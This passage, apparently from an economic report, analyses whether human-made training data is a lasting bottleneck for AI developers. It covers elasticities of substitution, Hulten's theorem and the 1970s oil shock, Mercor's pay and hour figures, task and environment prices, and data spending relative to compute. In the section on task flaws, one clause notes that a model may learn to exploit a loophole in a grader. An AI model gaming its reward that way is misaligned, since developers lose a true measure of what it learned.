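| 0.5 | 31% | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| 1 | 11% | 8.9 times | 79 times |
| 2 | 7% | 9.3 times | 91 times |

The two right-hand columns connect the example to bottleneck severity, which concerns an input that stops growing while the others continue. In this function, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies capability by ten. Increasing compute tenfold with data unchanged is therefore equivalent to increasing both tenfold and then removing 90% of the data, so capability falls short of a tenfold gain by the same 31%, 11% or 7%. The shortfall becomes large only if the elasticity is low and compute has far outgrown data. At an elasticity of 0.5, capability could never rise more than twentyfold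 on a fixed supply of data, however much compute the developer bought, while at 2 there is no limit.

Losing data would hurt capability much more than adding data would help, so an input like data can be indispensable even when a little more of it is worth almost nothing. With an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite supply of data would raise capability by only about 5%, roughly data's share of cost. Jones does the same calculation for software, which is about 2% of GDP, and finds that infinite software would make the economy only about 2% richer.

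These percentages depend on treating capability, which has no agreed unit, as a quantity that compute and data produce in proportion. They also depend on training methods staying the same. If researchers find an algorithm that learns ten times as much from each task, the same supply of tasks becomes as useful as one ten times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Ho and colleagues that most progress in algorithms has been of this kind, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. It also cites three papers that instead treat a lack of high-quality data as a possible limit.

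### Oil and the limits of Hulten's theorem

A theorem Charles Hulten proved in 1978 gives economists a reason to use spending to measure importance. In an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output by the size of that change multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If oil producers' sales equal 2% of GDP and they become 1% less efficient, output falls by 0.02%. The effect doesn't depend on anything else about the industry, including how easily its customers could switch to something else.

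Hulten's theorem holds for small shocks because, as in the spreadsheet example, prices measure what the last unit of each good is worth, and a small shock takes away only last units. For large shocks the theorem is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with American electricity production. A country that lost most of its electricity would suffer more than one that lost most of its Walmarts, because shoppers can go to other stores but factories can't run without power. Yet each has sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so the theorem predicts that the same shock to either would do equal harm.

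Baqaee and Farhi's main historical case is the oil crisis of the 1970s. The OPEC oil cartel began cutting supplies in 1973, and the price of a barrel rose from $3.50 in 1972 to $11 in 1974. The price peaked at $37 in 1980, after more restrictions in 1979 and the revolution in Iran. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% short of its trend between 1973 and 1980. They calculate the damage in two ways.

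- With the share from before the crisis, as in Hulten's theorem, the loss is 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23% of world output.
- With the average of the shares before and after, 4.7%, it is 0.61%.

The correction multiplies the loss by about 2.6. The size of the 13% shock is debatable, as they acknowledge, but it doesn't affect the multiplier, which depends only on the two shares.

The loss is still modest next to the attention the oil crisis attracted, and the 13% shortfall was far smaller than the 90% cut in the data example. But when oil supply shrank, the price rose so much that the share of income spent on oil quadrupled, which happens only when an input is hard to replace. Similarly, the cut in the data example raises data's share from 5% to 34% if the elasticity is 0.5, but lowers it to 1.6% if the elasticity is 2. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, therefore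 treats the change in an industry's share as the statistic to watch in a large disruption. He calculates that an oil shock of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

The comparison with oil has limits. Oil's share of spending rose while physical supply was falling behind its trend, so economists had good reason to interpret the rise as a sign of scarcity. Developers' spending on data, by contrast, has risen while the supply of data has, by every account, expanded quickly. Oil's share and its inflation-adjusted price had also returned to their starting levels by 1986, so a severe shortage can raise spending sharply and still end within about a decade.

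Hulten's theorem also requires competitive markets, in which no buyer or seller can influence prices. The data market has a few large buyers, secret contracts, and sellers whose exclusive datasets have no exact equivalent. If a buyer can hold prices down, or a seller can charge far above cost, sales are no longer a reliable measure of importance, even for small shocks.

Baqaee and Farhi note that whole industries tend to be poor substitutes for one another, while firms within an industry are good substitutes. Developers who left Scale in 2025 soon found other vendors, but that doesn't mean they could replace human data as a whole.

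### Spending on the tasks left to people

Automation can increase total payments to experts, so a rise in those payments doesn't prove that automation has failed. The simplest way this can happen is that automation makes each task cheaper and developers order more of them. Suppose an expert needs five hours to make one training task: one to devise it, three to write the supporting documents, and one to check that the grader works. If an AI model takes over the documents at almost no cost, each task needs only two hours of the expert's time. If the lower price leads the developer to order four times as many tasks, vendors pay for eight hours of expert work for every five they paid for before. At the same hourly rate, payments to experts rise 60%, even though AI now does what used to be 60% of the job. If the developer orders only twice as many tasks, payments fall by 20%.

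The general theory of this effect starts from William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy, because everything else becomes cheap around them. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build automation into it. In their model, output requires many different tasks, all poor substitutes for one another. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, their formula for the split in spending becomes

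spending on machine tasks ÷ spending on human tasks = [β/(1 − β)]² × (L/K)

where K is the amount of machine work and L the amount of human work. Two forces pull in opposite directions. Automating more tasks raises β and moves money to machines. A growing supply of machine work makes each machine task cheaper, and because buyers want only so much of each task, the money drifts back to people.

Suppose AI goes from doing half of the steps in making training data to doing three quarters. The first factor rises from 1 to 9. If the amount of AI work per hour of human work also grows ninefold, a modest increase by the standards of recent computing, people receive the same share of the money as before for doing half as many steps.

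Aghion, Jones and Jones simulate an economy in which a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year. The share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero, yet labour keeps earning around two thirds of all income. This result depends on tasks being hard to substitute for one another, and it would reverse if they were easy to substitute. It also depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the growth of machine work, and they admit that economists know too little to say which is faster.

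Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that still need people weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks were automated in which year, but the mechanism is relevant to training data. Automating the next step that still needs a person brings a much larger gain than improving a step AI already does.

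Jones illustrates both outcomes with occupations. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. A self-driving car, by contrast, does an Uber driver's whole job. It is hard to know in advance whether expert annotators are more like radiologists or Uber drivers, because payments to them may rise until AI takes over the last step, and then collapse. Rapid growth in spending on experts is therefore consistent with either a long dependence on people or nearly complete automation.

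### Does anyone know the elasticity between data and compute?

Nobody appears to have estimated how easily the inputs to AI can substitute for one another. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that the elasticities among these inputs "remain empirically undetermined", and they see evidence for both complementarity and substitution. The best models need enormous amounts of data and compute together, which suggests that the two are complements. Developers also use compute to generate synthetic data, which suggests that compute can substitute for data, though Oderinwale and Kazlauskas doubt that synthetic data can fully replace varied material from the real world. An estimate would require firm-level records that are not public. Cunningham and colleagues count how developers divide their research spending among staff, data and compute as one of the largest unknowns in the field.

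Several published numbers look like this elasticity but measure how much a little more data adds, not whether more compute could make up for less data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that language models improve with the size of their training text according to a power law with an exponent of about 0.3 to 0.5. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives similar figures for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and finds that doubling data, training steps and model size together always less than doubles the result.

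The closest actual estimate is for research compute and research staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used the quantity equation from step 3, with staff in place of data, to estimate how much more compute per employee the firms used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

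They got two estimates of the elasticity from the same fall in the wage share, depending on how they counted compute. Counting it in raw calculations gave 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. Counting it in experiments at the scale of the newest models gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments hardly replace each other. These experiments became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper, because the newest models keep growing.

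Neither answer deserves much confidence, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024. But the gap between the answers shows how much the result depends on the choice of unit, and the same problem arises with data. A developer can count all tasks, or only those that its newest model still fails often enough to learn from. If tasks have to become steadily more complex to stay useful, as Jerry Wu of Halluminate says, the price of a task of fixed difficulty may fall while the price of a useful task rises. Tasks could then look abundant overall even though useful ones were scarce.

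There is probably no single elasticity, either. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides possible shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as further coding tasks at the same difficulty, and models can probably produce much of that with compute. Quality means better demonstrations of the same skills, which models may be able to supply by thinking for longer, using more compute. Coverage means knowledge that is absent from the existing data, such as how to operate a particular machine in a factory, and it is hard to see how more compute would produce that. A developer could have a high elasticity for coding tasks and a low one for factory work in the same year.

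Elasticities also depend on the time horizon. Over a few months a developer has little choice but to pay for the data its existing methods need, but over a few years it can look for methods that need less. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital and labour replace each other more easily once firms can automate more tasks, so a low elasticity estimated from today's contracts would not show that the dependence on data is permanent.

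### Four tests of lasting scarcity

Without an estimate of the elasticity, we need other evidence to tell whether developers face a lasting shortage or a transition to AI-made data. Four measurements would be especially useful: the input's price at constant quality, its share of costs, the share of the work that AI does, and the effect of a cut in supply.

The constant-quality price is the price of the same piece of work at two dates, such as a legal task that takes an experienced lawyer ten hours. This price should fall if AI tools are automating more of the work, and hold steady or rise if people remain essential and few of them have the skills. Economists adjust computer prices for changes in quality by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory. One could do the same for tasks, treating the hours of work, the expert's qualifications and a given model's pass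 rate as the features.

A price increase would still need an explanation. *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike* (Ryan and Michieka, 2024) confirms Lutz Kilian's earlier finding that the effects of a higher oil price depend on whether supply has shrunk or demand has grown. If developers all want lawyers in the same quarter, lawyers' rates will rise until vendors recruit more of them, which could happen within a year. Rates that stayed high for several years despite heavy recruiting would be much better evidence of lasting scarcity.

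The cost share becomes far more informative once the price is known, because the two together imply an elasticity:

σ = 1 − (change in the logarithm of the spending ratio) ÷ (change in the logarithm of the price ratio)

If the price of data relative to compute halves, σ is 0.5 if the ratio of data to compute spending falls by 29%, and 1.5 if the ratio rises by 41%. The formula assumes that training methods did not change while the price did. That is a bad assumption for 2024 to 2026, because the shift to reinforcement learning would look like substitution. The calculation would be more reliable for one established type of data, such as ranked answers, than for a developer's whole budget.

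The share of the work done by AI has to be measured in hours or steps rather than money, because people can keep receiving most of the payments while doing less and less of the work. A useful figure is the human time spent on each task that a developer accepts. If that time fell from ten hours to one while models trained on the tasks improved as much as before, the shift from human to AI work would be well under way, even if total payments to experts had doubled. The kind of human work that remained would also matter. As models improve, people could soon stop having to correct their slips but might still be needed to decide whether a legal argument is sound.

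The most direct test would be to cut the supply of data and measure how much capability falls, since that drop is what bottleneck severity means. The cut has to be large. If data makes up 5% of spending, removing 10% of it lowers capability by 0.55% when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 0.51% when it is 2, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. Removing 90% makes the difference clear, with capability falling by 31% in the first case and 7% in the second.

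Oderinwale and Kazlauskas suggest combining controlled experiments with natural ones, in which access to data changes for some outside reason. The disruptions at Scale and Mercor make poor natural experiments, because customers who left could buy the same kind of data elsewhere. Even if developers stopped buying data completely, the effects would take time to appear, because they could reuse the data they already own until it no longer improved their models.

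A developer could run the controlled version privately for a single skill. It would train one model on all the tasks it had bought and a second on a tenth of them, then spend what the missing tasks cost on extra compute to generate replacements. If the second model caught up, compute would be a good substitute for purchased data in that skill. If it stayed behind even with a much larger compute budget, purchased data would be a real bottleneck.

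## Have prices risen, or only volumes?

Published prices are scarcer than published revenues, and most show what experts earn rather than what developers pay for a finished task. At Mercor, average pay rose by about 30% in the year to October 2026, while hours worked roughly doubled. Most of the growth therefore came from volume, and the 30% rise may not mean that the same work became more expensive.

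### What experts earn

Mercor is the only vendor whose pay figures form anything like a series. *The Horizon of Expertise*, a post by Mercor's investor Felicis on the October 2025 funding round, says experts earned an average of $85 an hour and more than $1.5 million a day in total. In January 2026, Mercor's website listed $86 an hour and about $2 million a day (Fortune, 2026). By July, Mercor was advertising more than $95 an hour and $4 million a day. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives an average of $110 an hour for October 2026, and Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* puts daily payments that month at still "over $4 million". Dividing daily payments by average hourly pay gives a rough number of hours worked per day.

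| Date | Average pay per hour | Payments per day | Hours worked per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $85 | $1.5 million | about 17,600 |
| January 2026 | $86 | $2 million | about 23,300 |
| July 2026 | $95 | $4 million | about 42,100 |
| October 2026 | $110 | $4 million | about 36,400 |

These numbers are rounded and promotional, and rounding may explain the apparent fall in hours after July. But the payments fit the leaked accounts, since two thirds of June's $167 million in revenue is about $3.7 million a day. Over the whole year, payments grew about 2.7 times, hours 2.1 times and average pay 1.3 times. In proportional terms, roughly three quarters of the growth came from more hours.

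The other quarter is not necessarily a price increase, because the average also moves when a vendor hires different people. For example, if generalists earn $50 an hour and lawyers earn $150, average pay rises from $85 to $110 when lawyers go from 35% to 60% of the hours, even though neither rate changes. Mercor does not publish the breakdown that would show whether this happened, but Fortune saw its listings range from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. A shift towards lower-paid work could equally have hidden a real increase in lawyers' pay.

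The same thing happened on a larger scale when developers moved from crowd workers to professionals. The blogger andersonbcdefg recalls in *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* that people in developing countries, earning less than the minimum wage, used to write and rank most of the example conversations. In 2023 researchers began to find that language models did better than crowd workers at various text annotation tasks. Vendors now hire software engineers and people with doctorates at $50 to $200 an hour. If the crowd workers earned, say, $5 an hour and their replacements earn $100, average pay has risen twentyfold. Yet the constant-quality price of the crowd workers' old job, such as choosing the better of two chat replies, has fallen to almost nothing because a model can do it.

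Plenty of lower-paid work remains. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026), a guide for applicants, puts average US pay for all AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026, with the bottom quarter at about $20 and the top tenth above $100. Mercor's own average therefore does not represent the whole market well.

The rates in headlines are even less informative. In February, Advisor Perspectives published *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Each number is a ceiling for a particular opening, so the drop from $1,000 to $400 does not show that top pay fell by 60% in eight months. As EconoTimes points out, the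 listings also do not show how common such work is or how steadily contractors can get it.

The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison is *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs, a job board that gathers other platforms' listings. It sorts roles open to US residents by kind of work and gives each platform's median advertised rate. In early December 2026, the best-paying platform in the typical category offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, Surge's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. Some of that gap must reflect the people each platform wants, since the category covers many jobs. In mathematics and science, five platforms had medians between $75 and $114, while Invisible's was $37.

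With gaps this wide, the average advertised rate could double just because a higher-paying platform posted a larger share of the listings. The rate card covers only 28 days, so it can compare platforms but can't show whether rates rose over a longer period. Advertised rates also include jobs that nobody has accepted. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 an hour across all the board's listings, less than half of Mercor's October average.

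### What tasks and environments cost

For finished products, the best evidence is still Barber and Denain's interviews from early 2026. Several interviewees agreed that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Prices of $20,000 exist for especially complex software engineering tasks but are rare. A researcher at one of the newer developers had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy 150 to 2,500 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. One founder said seven figures a quarter was common.

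Environments vary even more. One interviewee mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack, while OpenAI paid about $20,000 for each simple website copy. A developer that bought ten simple copies one year and ten Slack-like copies the next would pay fifteen times as much per environment, even if neither price had changed. According to andersonbcdefg, developers regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of business programs such as Linear and Salesforce. It is hard to know whether those deals were for better copies, more tasks or exclusive rights.

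Exclusive rights alone can explain a large difference in price. An exclusive task costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one ($1,600 to $2,000 instead of $400), about what one would expect if the vendor could otherwise sell it to four or five developers. If developers stopped insisting on exclusivity, the price each of them paid would fall by 75–80%, even though the work of making the task had not changed. Any comparison of two prices that ignores the terms of sale could therefore be wrong by a factor of four or five in either direction.

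Nobody appears to have published comparable task prices since. Mercor's leaked documents give its revenue but not the number of tasks it sold. Sean Cai, who evaluates models and environments for developers, described the market at a conference in 2026 without quoting a price per task. The range of $200 to $2,000 is therefore a single observation and cannot show a trend.

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should already be spending around $500 per task, and predicted that within about a year they would pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. About six months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain reported were below the predicted level, though the highest were getting close. No public figures show whether prices reached that level by August 2026.

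### Expensive training runs can justify expensive tasks

The forecast depends on the cost of computing, because every attempt a model makes at a task uses computing power that the developer could have sold to customers. Erdil and colleagues estimate the value of that computing power as follows.

1. An attempt at a difficult task would soon run to about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At $15 per million tokens, which was what xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model, one attempt costs $7.50.
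2. A training run includes 64 attempts at each task, which cost $480.
3. Developers reuse a task about five times across research and final training, so the total is $2,400.

Attempts were only about 100,000 tokens long when they wrote, and at that length the same calculation gives $480, close to their figure of $500. They conclude that a developer about to spend $2,400 on computing would be foolish to buy a $100 task to save money, because a poor task wastes the computing too.

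Ryan Greenblatt made a much lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He guessed that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. The first estimate assumes 320 attempts (64 in each of five runs), which is within his range, but its cost per attempt is 7.5 to 75 times higher.

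There are good reasons to think $7.50 is too high for a typical attempt. The price customers pay includes the developer's profit, and forgone sales are a real cost only if the developer could have found buyers for the extra output. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also notes that the price of running a model at a given level of capability falls rapidly. But attempts have been getting longer. A reader who commented on Redwood Research's post thought Greenblatt's total was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, since a developer might well want about 10,000 attempts per task. At Greenblatt's cost per attempt, that would come to $1,000 to $10,000.

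The exact cost of computing matters because it can decide which kind of task is worth buying. Suppose a vendor offers quick tasks, which take an expert one hour and cost $100, and careful tasks, which take ten hours and cost $1,000. A flaw makes training useless on 40% of the quick tasks and 10% of the careful ones, and the developer discovers the flaws only after training. The cost of each sound task is then the price of a task plus the cost of computing for it, divided by the share of tasks that are sound.

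| Computing per task | Cost per sound task, quick kind | Cost per sound task, careful kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $480 | $967 | $1,644 |
| $1,000 | $1,833 | $2,222 |
| $2,400 | $4,167 | $3,778 |

The developer should switch to careful tasks, which cost ten times as much each, once computing costs more than $1,700 per task. To get 1,000 sound tasks, it then spends $1.1 million instead of $167,000 and uses 11,100 hours of expert work instead of 1,670. An outsider would see prices and spending rise sharply, but only because training runs became more expensive. The expert still earns $100 an hour, and both kinds of task cost what they did before.

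With these numbers, Greenblatt's whole range falls below the $1,700 threshold, so quick tasks would remain the better buy. A developer could make them even more attractive by running a few attempts at each task and discarding flawed tasks before using the rest of the computing. But this catches only flaws that appear early, and a loophole in the grader may not show up until the model has learned to exploit it.

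Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which sells carefully built tasks, and their article ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They also predict that developers will turn away from cheap contractors and automatically generated tasks, which compete with Mechanize's products. Their reasoning is still worth taking seriously, because it does not depend on a shortage of experts and anyone can redo the arithmetic with other numbers. Greenblatt, who was not selling tasks, also thought it reasonable for a developer to spend an amount on each task that is within a factor of about ten of the computing cost. That range is wide, since a developer that spends $2,400 on computing could pay either $240 or $2,400 for the task and satisfy his rule.

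Total spending also cannot show whether developers have bought many cheap environments or fewer expensive ones. Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

### What limits the supply of good tasks

The switch to careful tasks leaves expert pay unchanged only if vendors can find the extra hours at the same rate. Mercor's founders imply that those hours are scarce, writing that "The bottleneck isn't compute. It's human intelligence". But the company also claims more than five million experts, of whom about 30,000 (0.6%) work in a given week, according to both Advisor Perspectives in February 2026 and 凤凰网 in October.

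Five million probably includes many people who signed up and never did any work. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the pool at 300,000 professionals, more than 100,000 of whom Mercor has hired at some point. Even in that smaller pool, only about one in ten, or 30,000 people, work in any given week. At October's rate of roughly 36,400 hours a day, they would each average only eight or nine hours a week, up from about four a year earlier. Unless journalists are repeating an outdated figure of 30,000, Mercor doubled its hours mainly by giving more work to the same number of people.

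The experience of Katya, the contractor whose first project Mercor cancelled, fits this picture. She waited several weeks between her interview and her first offer. When a second project came up, the onboarding call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, early on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. In this account, experts are waiting for work and vendors are not waiting for experts. But Katya's field was marketing copy, where AI had already destroyed many jobs, and a radiologist with a full-time hospital post would be much harder to hire at short notice.

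The whole workforce is also small compared with the professions it draws on. Mercor's October hours equal about 6,400 full-time jobs, spread over hundreds of occupations, while the United States alone has more than a million lawyers. Vendors may run short of people in narrow specialties, which would explain some of the $400 listings, but a general shortage of professionals is implausible at this scale.

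"Finding the experts isn't that hard," one founder told Barber and Denain, "but managing them and doing quality control is hard." A researcher at a newer developer told them it is difficult to find people who can oversee the work, keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't pasting in answers from a language model. One researcher complained that many vendors use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

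Part of the problem is that a good task writer needs both knowledge of the profession and a sense of what the newest models can do, which comes from using them constantly. Few people are both lawyers and heavy users of AI coding tools, for example. So the scarce people may be a small group of reviewers and project leads. Vendors employ many of them as staff, so average contractor pay would not include their wages, although the prices vendors charge developers would reflect the cost of their work.

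Vendors' margins are a partial check on whether experts are the scarce input. If they were, they could demand a larger share of what developers pay, and vendors would keep less. At Mercor, the contractors' share instead fell from about 73% to 67% as gross margin rose from 27% to 33%. At those shares, the October averages imply that a developer paid about $116 for an hour of expert work in 2025 and about $164 a year later, an increase of 41%, while the expert's pay rose 29%.

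茄子 reports that Mercor expects a margin of 46% next year and 56% in 2030. At 46%, a developer would pay about $204 for an hour of work that still earned the expert $110. Companies make forecasts like these to attract investors, and this one depends on developers accepting the higher price instead of hiring the experts themselves, as several already do. A margin can also rise without a price increase, because a vendor that sells one dataset to four developers pays its experts only once. But if Mercor can keep its margin while selling custom work, it must be selling something that developers struggle to do for themselves, most likely organising and checking the work rather than finding the experts.

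Developers' habit of spreading orders over many vendors is harder to interpret. Cai (2026), in *State of Data*, reports that they each work with 20 to 30 vendors because they doubt that any one vendor can keep up quality as orders grow. He expects this to last. That agrees with the interviews. But Anthropic, at least, may also want vendors to undercut one another. Kourabi and Patel believe that managing so many vendors takes so much effort that Anthropic has built a platform to do it and makes vendors follow common technical standards in most fields. Both motives could be at work, but they would affect prices differently. If quality is scarce, the vendors who can supply it should be able to charge more every year, while competition should push down the price of whatever many vendors can make.

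Buyers may also find it hard to tell records of real work from exercises that experts made up. Cai alleges that vendors routinely sell such exercises as real records. If a developer can't verify the difference, it won't pay full price for genuine records, and vendors who make the effort to obtain them lose out. A low price would then reflect buyers' mistrust rather than ample supply.

andersonbcdefg predicts that high prices will attract their own remedy, as unemployed computer science graduates, copies of Claude and free open-source environments all compete for the same customers. That seems likely for simple website copies. It is less convincing for the expensive products, because the newcomers would bring more builders to a market that is already short of people to check what builders make.

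### What a usable price series would contain

The prices are therefore evidence only that developers buy many more hours of expert work than they did in 2025, and that they buy harder and more carefully made products. Average pay at Mercor has risen too, but public information doesn't show whether the same lawyer is paid more or there are simply more lawyers. The evidence for a general shortage of experts is weak. There is better evidence, mostly from people who work in the business, that checked tasks are scarce.

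A more informative price series would track a fixed list of jobs. One might be a rubric for reviewing a commercial lease, written by a lawyer with ten years' experience, checked by a second lawyer and sold without exclusive rights. Every six months, the series would record what developers paid for that job, the hours each lawyer spent on it, and the vendor's margin. Keeping the terms of sale constant removes the four- or fivefold price difference that exclusivity makes, and using prices paid instead of advertised rates excludes openings that nobody filled. The series should also include the share of tasks buyers rejected, since a $500 task costs $1,000 if half of the deliveries are unusable.

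Some of this data would not be hard to collect. AITraining.jobs recalculates its rates every day. A few years of its records, matched by platform and occupation, would show whether, for example, a platform had raised the pay it offers doctors. Developers and vendors already have the rest in their invoices and acceptance records.

The series would also need two pass rates for each task. One, from an old model that never changes, would show whether tasks from different years are equally hard. The other, from the developer's newest model, would show whether that model can still learn from the task. If a lease rubric of the same difficulty cost $1,500 in both 2026 and 2028, but the price of a task that the newest model still failed rose from $1,500 to $6,000, then lawyers would be no scarcer than before. The developer's problem would be that its models were becoming too capable for the tasks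 an ordinary lawyer could write in a day.

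## How large is the spending beside compute and research staff?

AI companies probably spend ten to twenty times as much on compute as on data. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave that range in an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). (This is not the Patel who counted environment startups with Kourabi.) Greenblatt called the range only his sense of the split and said it varies between companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts have since made it possible to check the range, and it holds up fairly well. But the ratio depends heavily on which spending one compares with data, and a reasonable-sounding choice can change it from 20:1 to 1:1.

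### Data in OpenAI's and Anthropic's budgets

Barber and Denain got a similar ratio early in 2026. They compared the $1 billion that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending on environments with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026, roughly double what it spent in 2025. Research compute is the computing a developer uses to build models rather than to serve customers.

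This comparison is rough because it sets one company's possible spending against another's projected spending and leaves out rankings, rubrics and other human data. The $1 billion was also probably a ceiling. If Anthropic spent $450 million on environments, the most Wing's estimate allows, the ratio would be about 42 to 1.

OpenAI's results for 2025 allow a better comparison. Its total costs exceeded $34 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). Research and development cost $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot, and $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing. That payment is close to the roughly $9.5 billion of research compute implied by Barber and Denain's projection for 2025. Running the models for customers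 probably accounts for most of another $7.5 billion in costs.

OpenAI's spending on data is not public. Hovde estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year. The Verge puts the industry's total at $10 billion, most of it from about five companies, which would mean closer to $2 billion each.

Only a small part of research compute goes into the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. The table assumes the same share for 2025.

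| What to compare data with | OpenAI, 2025 | Ratio if data cost $1 billion | Ratio if data cost $2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs | about $1 billion | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| All research compute | about $10.6 billion | 11 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| All compute, including customers' use | about $18 billion | 18 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| All research and development, including staff | $19.2 billion | 19 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
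| All costs | over $34 billion | 34 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Greenblatt asked Patel how developers' total spending splits between data and compute, which corresponds to the third row. Patel's range is about right for that row but looks a little high for research compute alone.

Data's share does not seem to have risen much either. OpenAI's research compute spending roughly doubled from $5 billion in 2024 to about $10 billion in 2025. The revenue of the best-known data vendors also about doubled, from $2 billion to perhaps $4 billion, and reaching $4 billion requires generous assumptions about Scale and Surge. The Verge's $10 billion figure would mean faster growth, but it includes firms and in-house work that the 2024 total leaves out. So data spending may have grown just because AI companies' overall budgets did.

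Staff also cost much more than data. Anthropic reported $1.7 billion of employee compensation for the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That implies about 5,300 employees, including salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter, including the computing that serves customers (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). If Anthropic spends $1 billion a year on data, or $250 million a quarter, it spends about seven times as much on staff and about 22 times as much on compute.

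OpenAI's stock awards came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The company took in $10 billion and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion before those awards, so its costs for the quarter were at least $23.5 billion. Mercor's revenue from all its customers, at its June rate, is $500 million a quarter, or about 2% of OpenAI's costs.

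### Why Kang finds that data costs more than compute

Daniel Kang, who told The Verge that human data will be the main bottleneck, has published an estimate that looks like the reverse of Greenblatt's. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the total 2024 revenue of labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total compute cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

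They say in a footnote that they counted only the final training runs, without the research that came before. That choice is enough to explain the disagreement. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, two and a half times the roughly $2 billion that Scale, Surge and Mercor earned from all their customers. The comparison is also uneven because the vendors' revenue includes Scale's government work and data that developers bought for experiments, unreleased models and tests, while the compute total excludes all comparable spending.

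In one of Zhu and Kang's cases, the ratio of data spending to compute spending depends heavily on which compute is counted. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent about $500,000 on compute for the reinforcement learning that produced its M1 model, using about 140,000 training samples. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to label each sample, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the compute cost. But MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over the year to September 2025, according to Denain and Wu. The $14 million is about a tenth of that, which is the lower end of Greenblatt's range.

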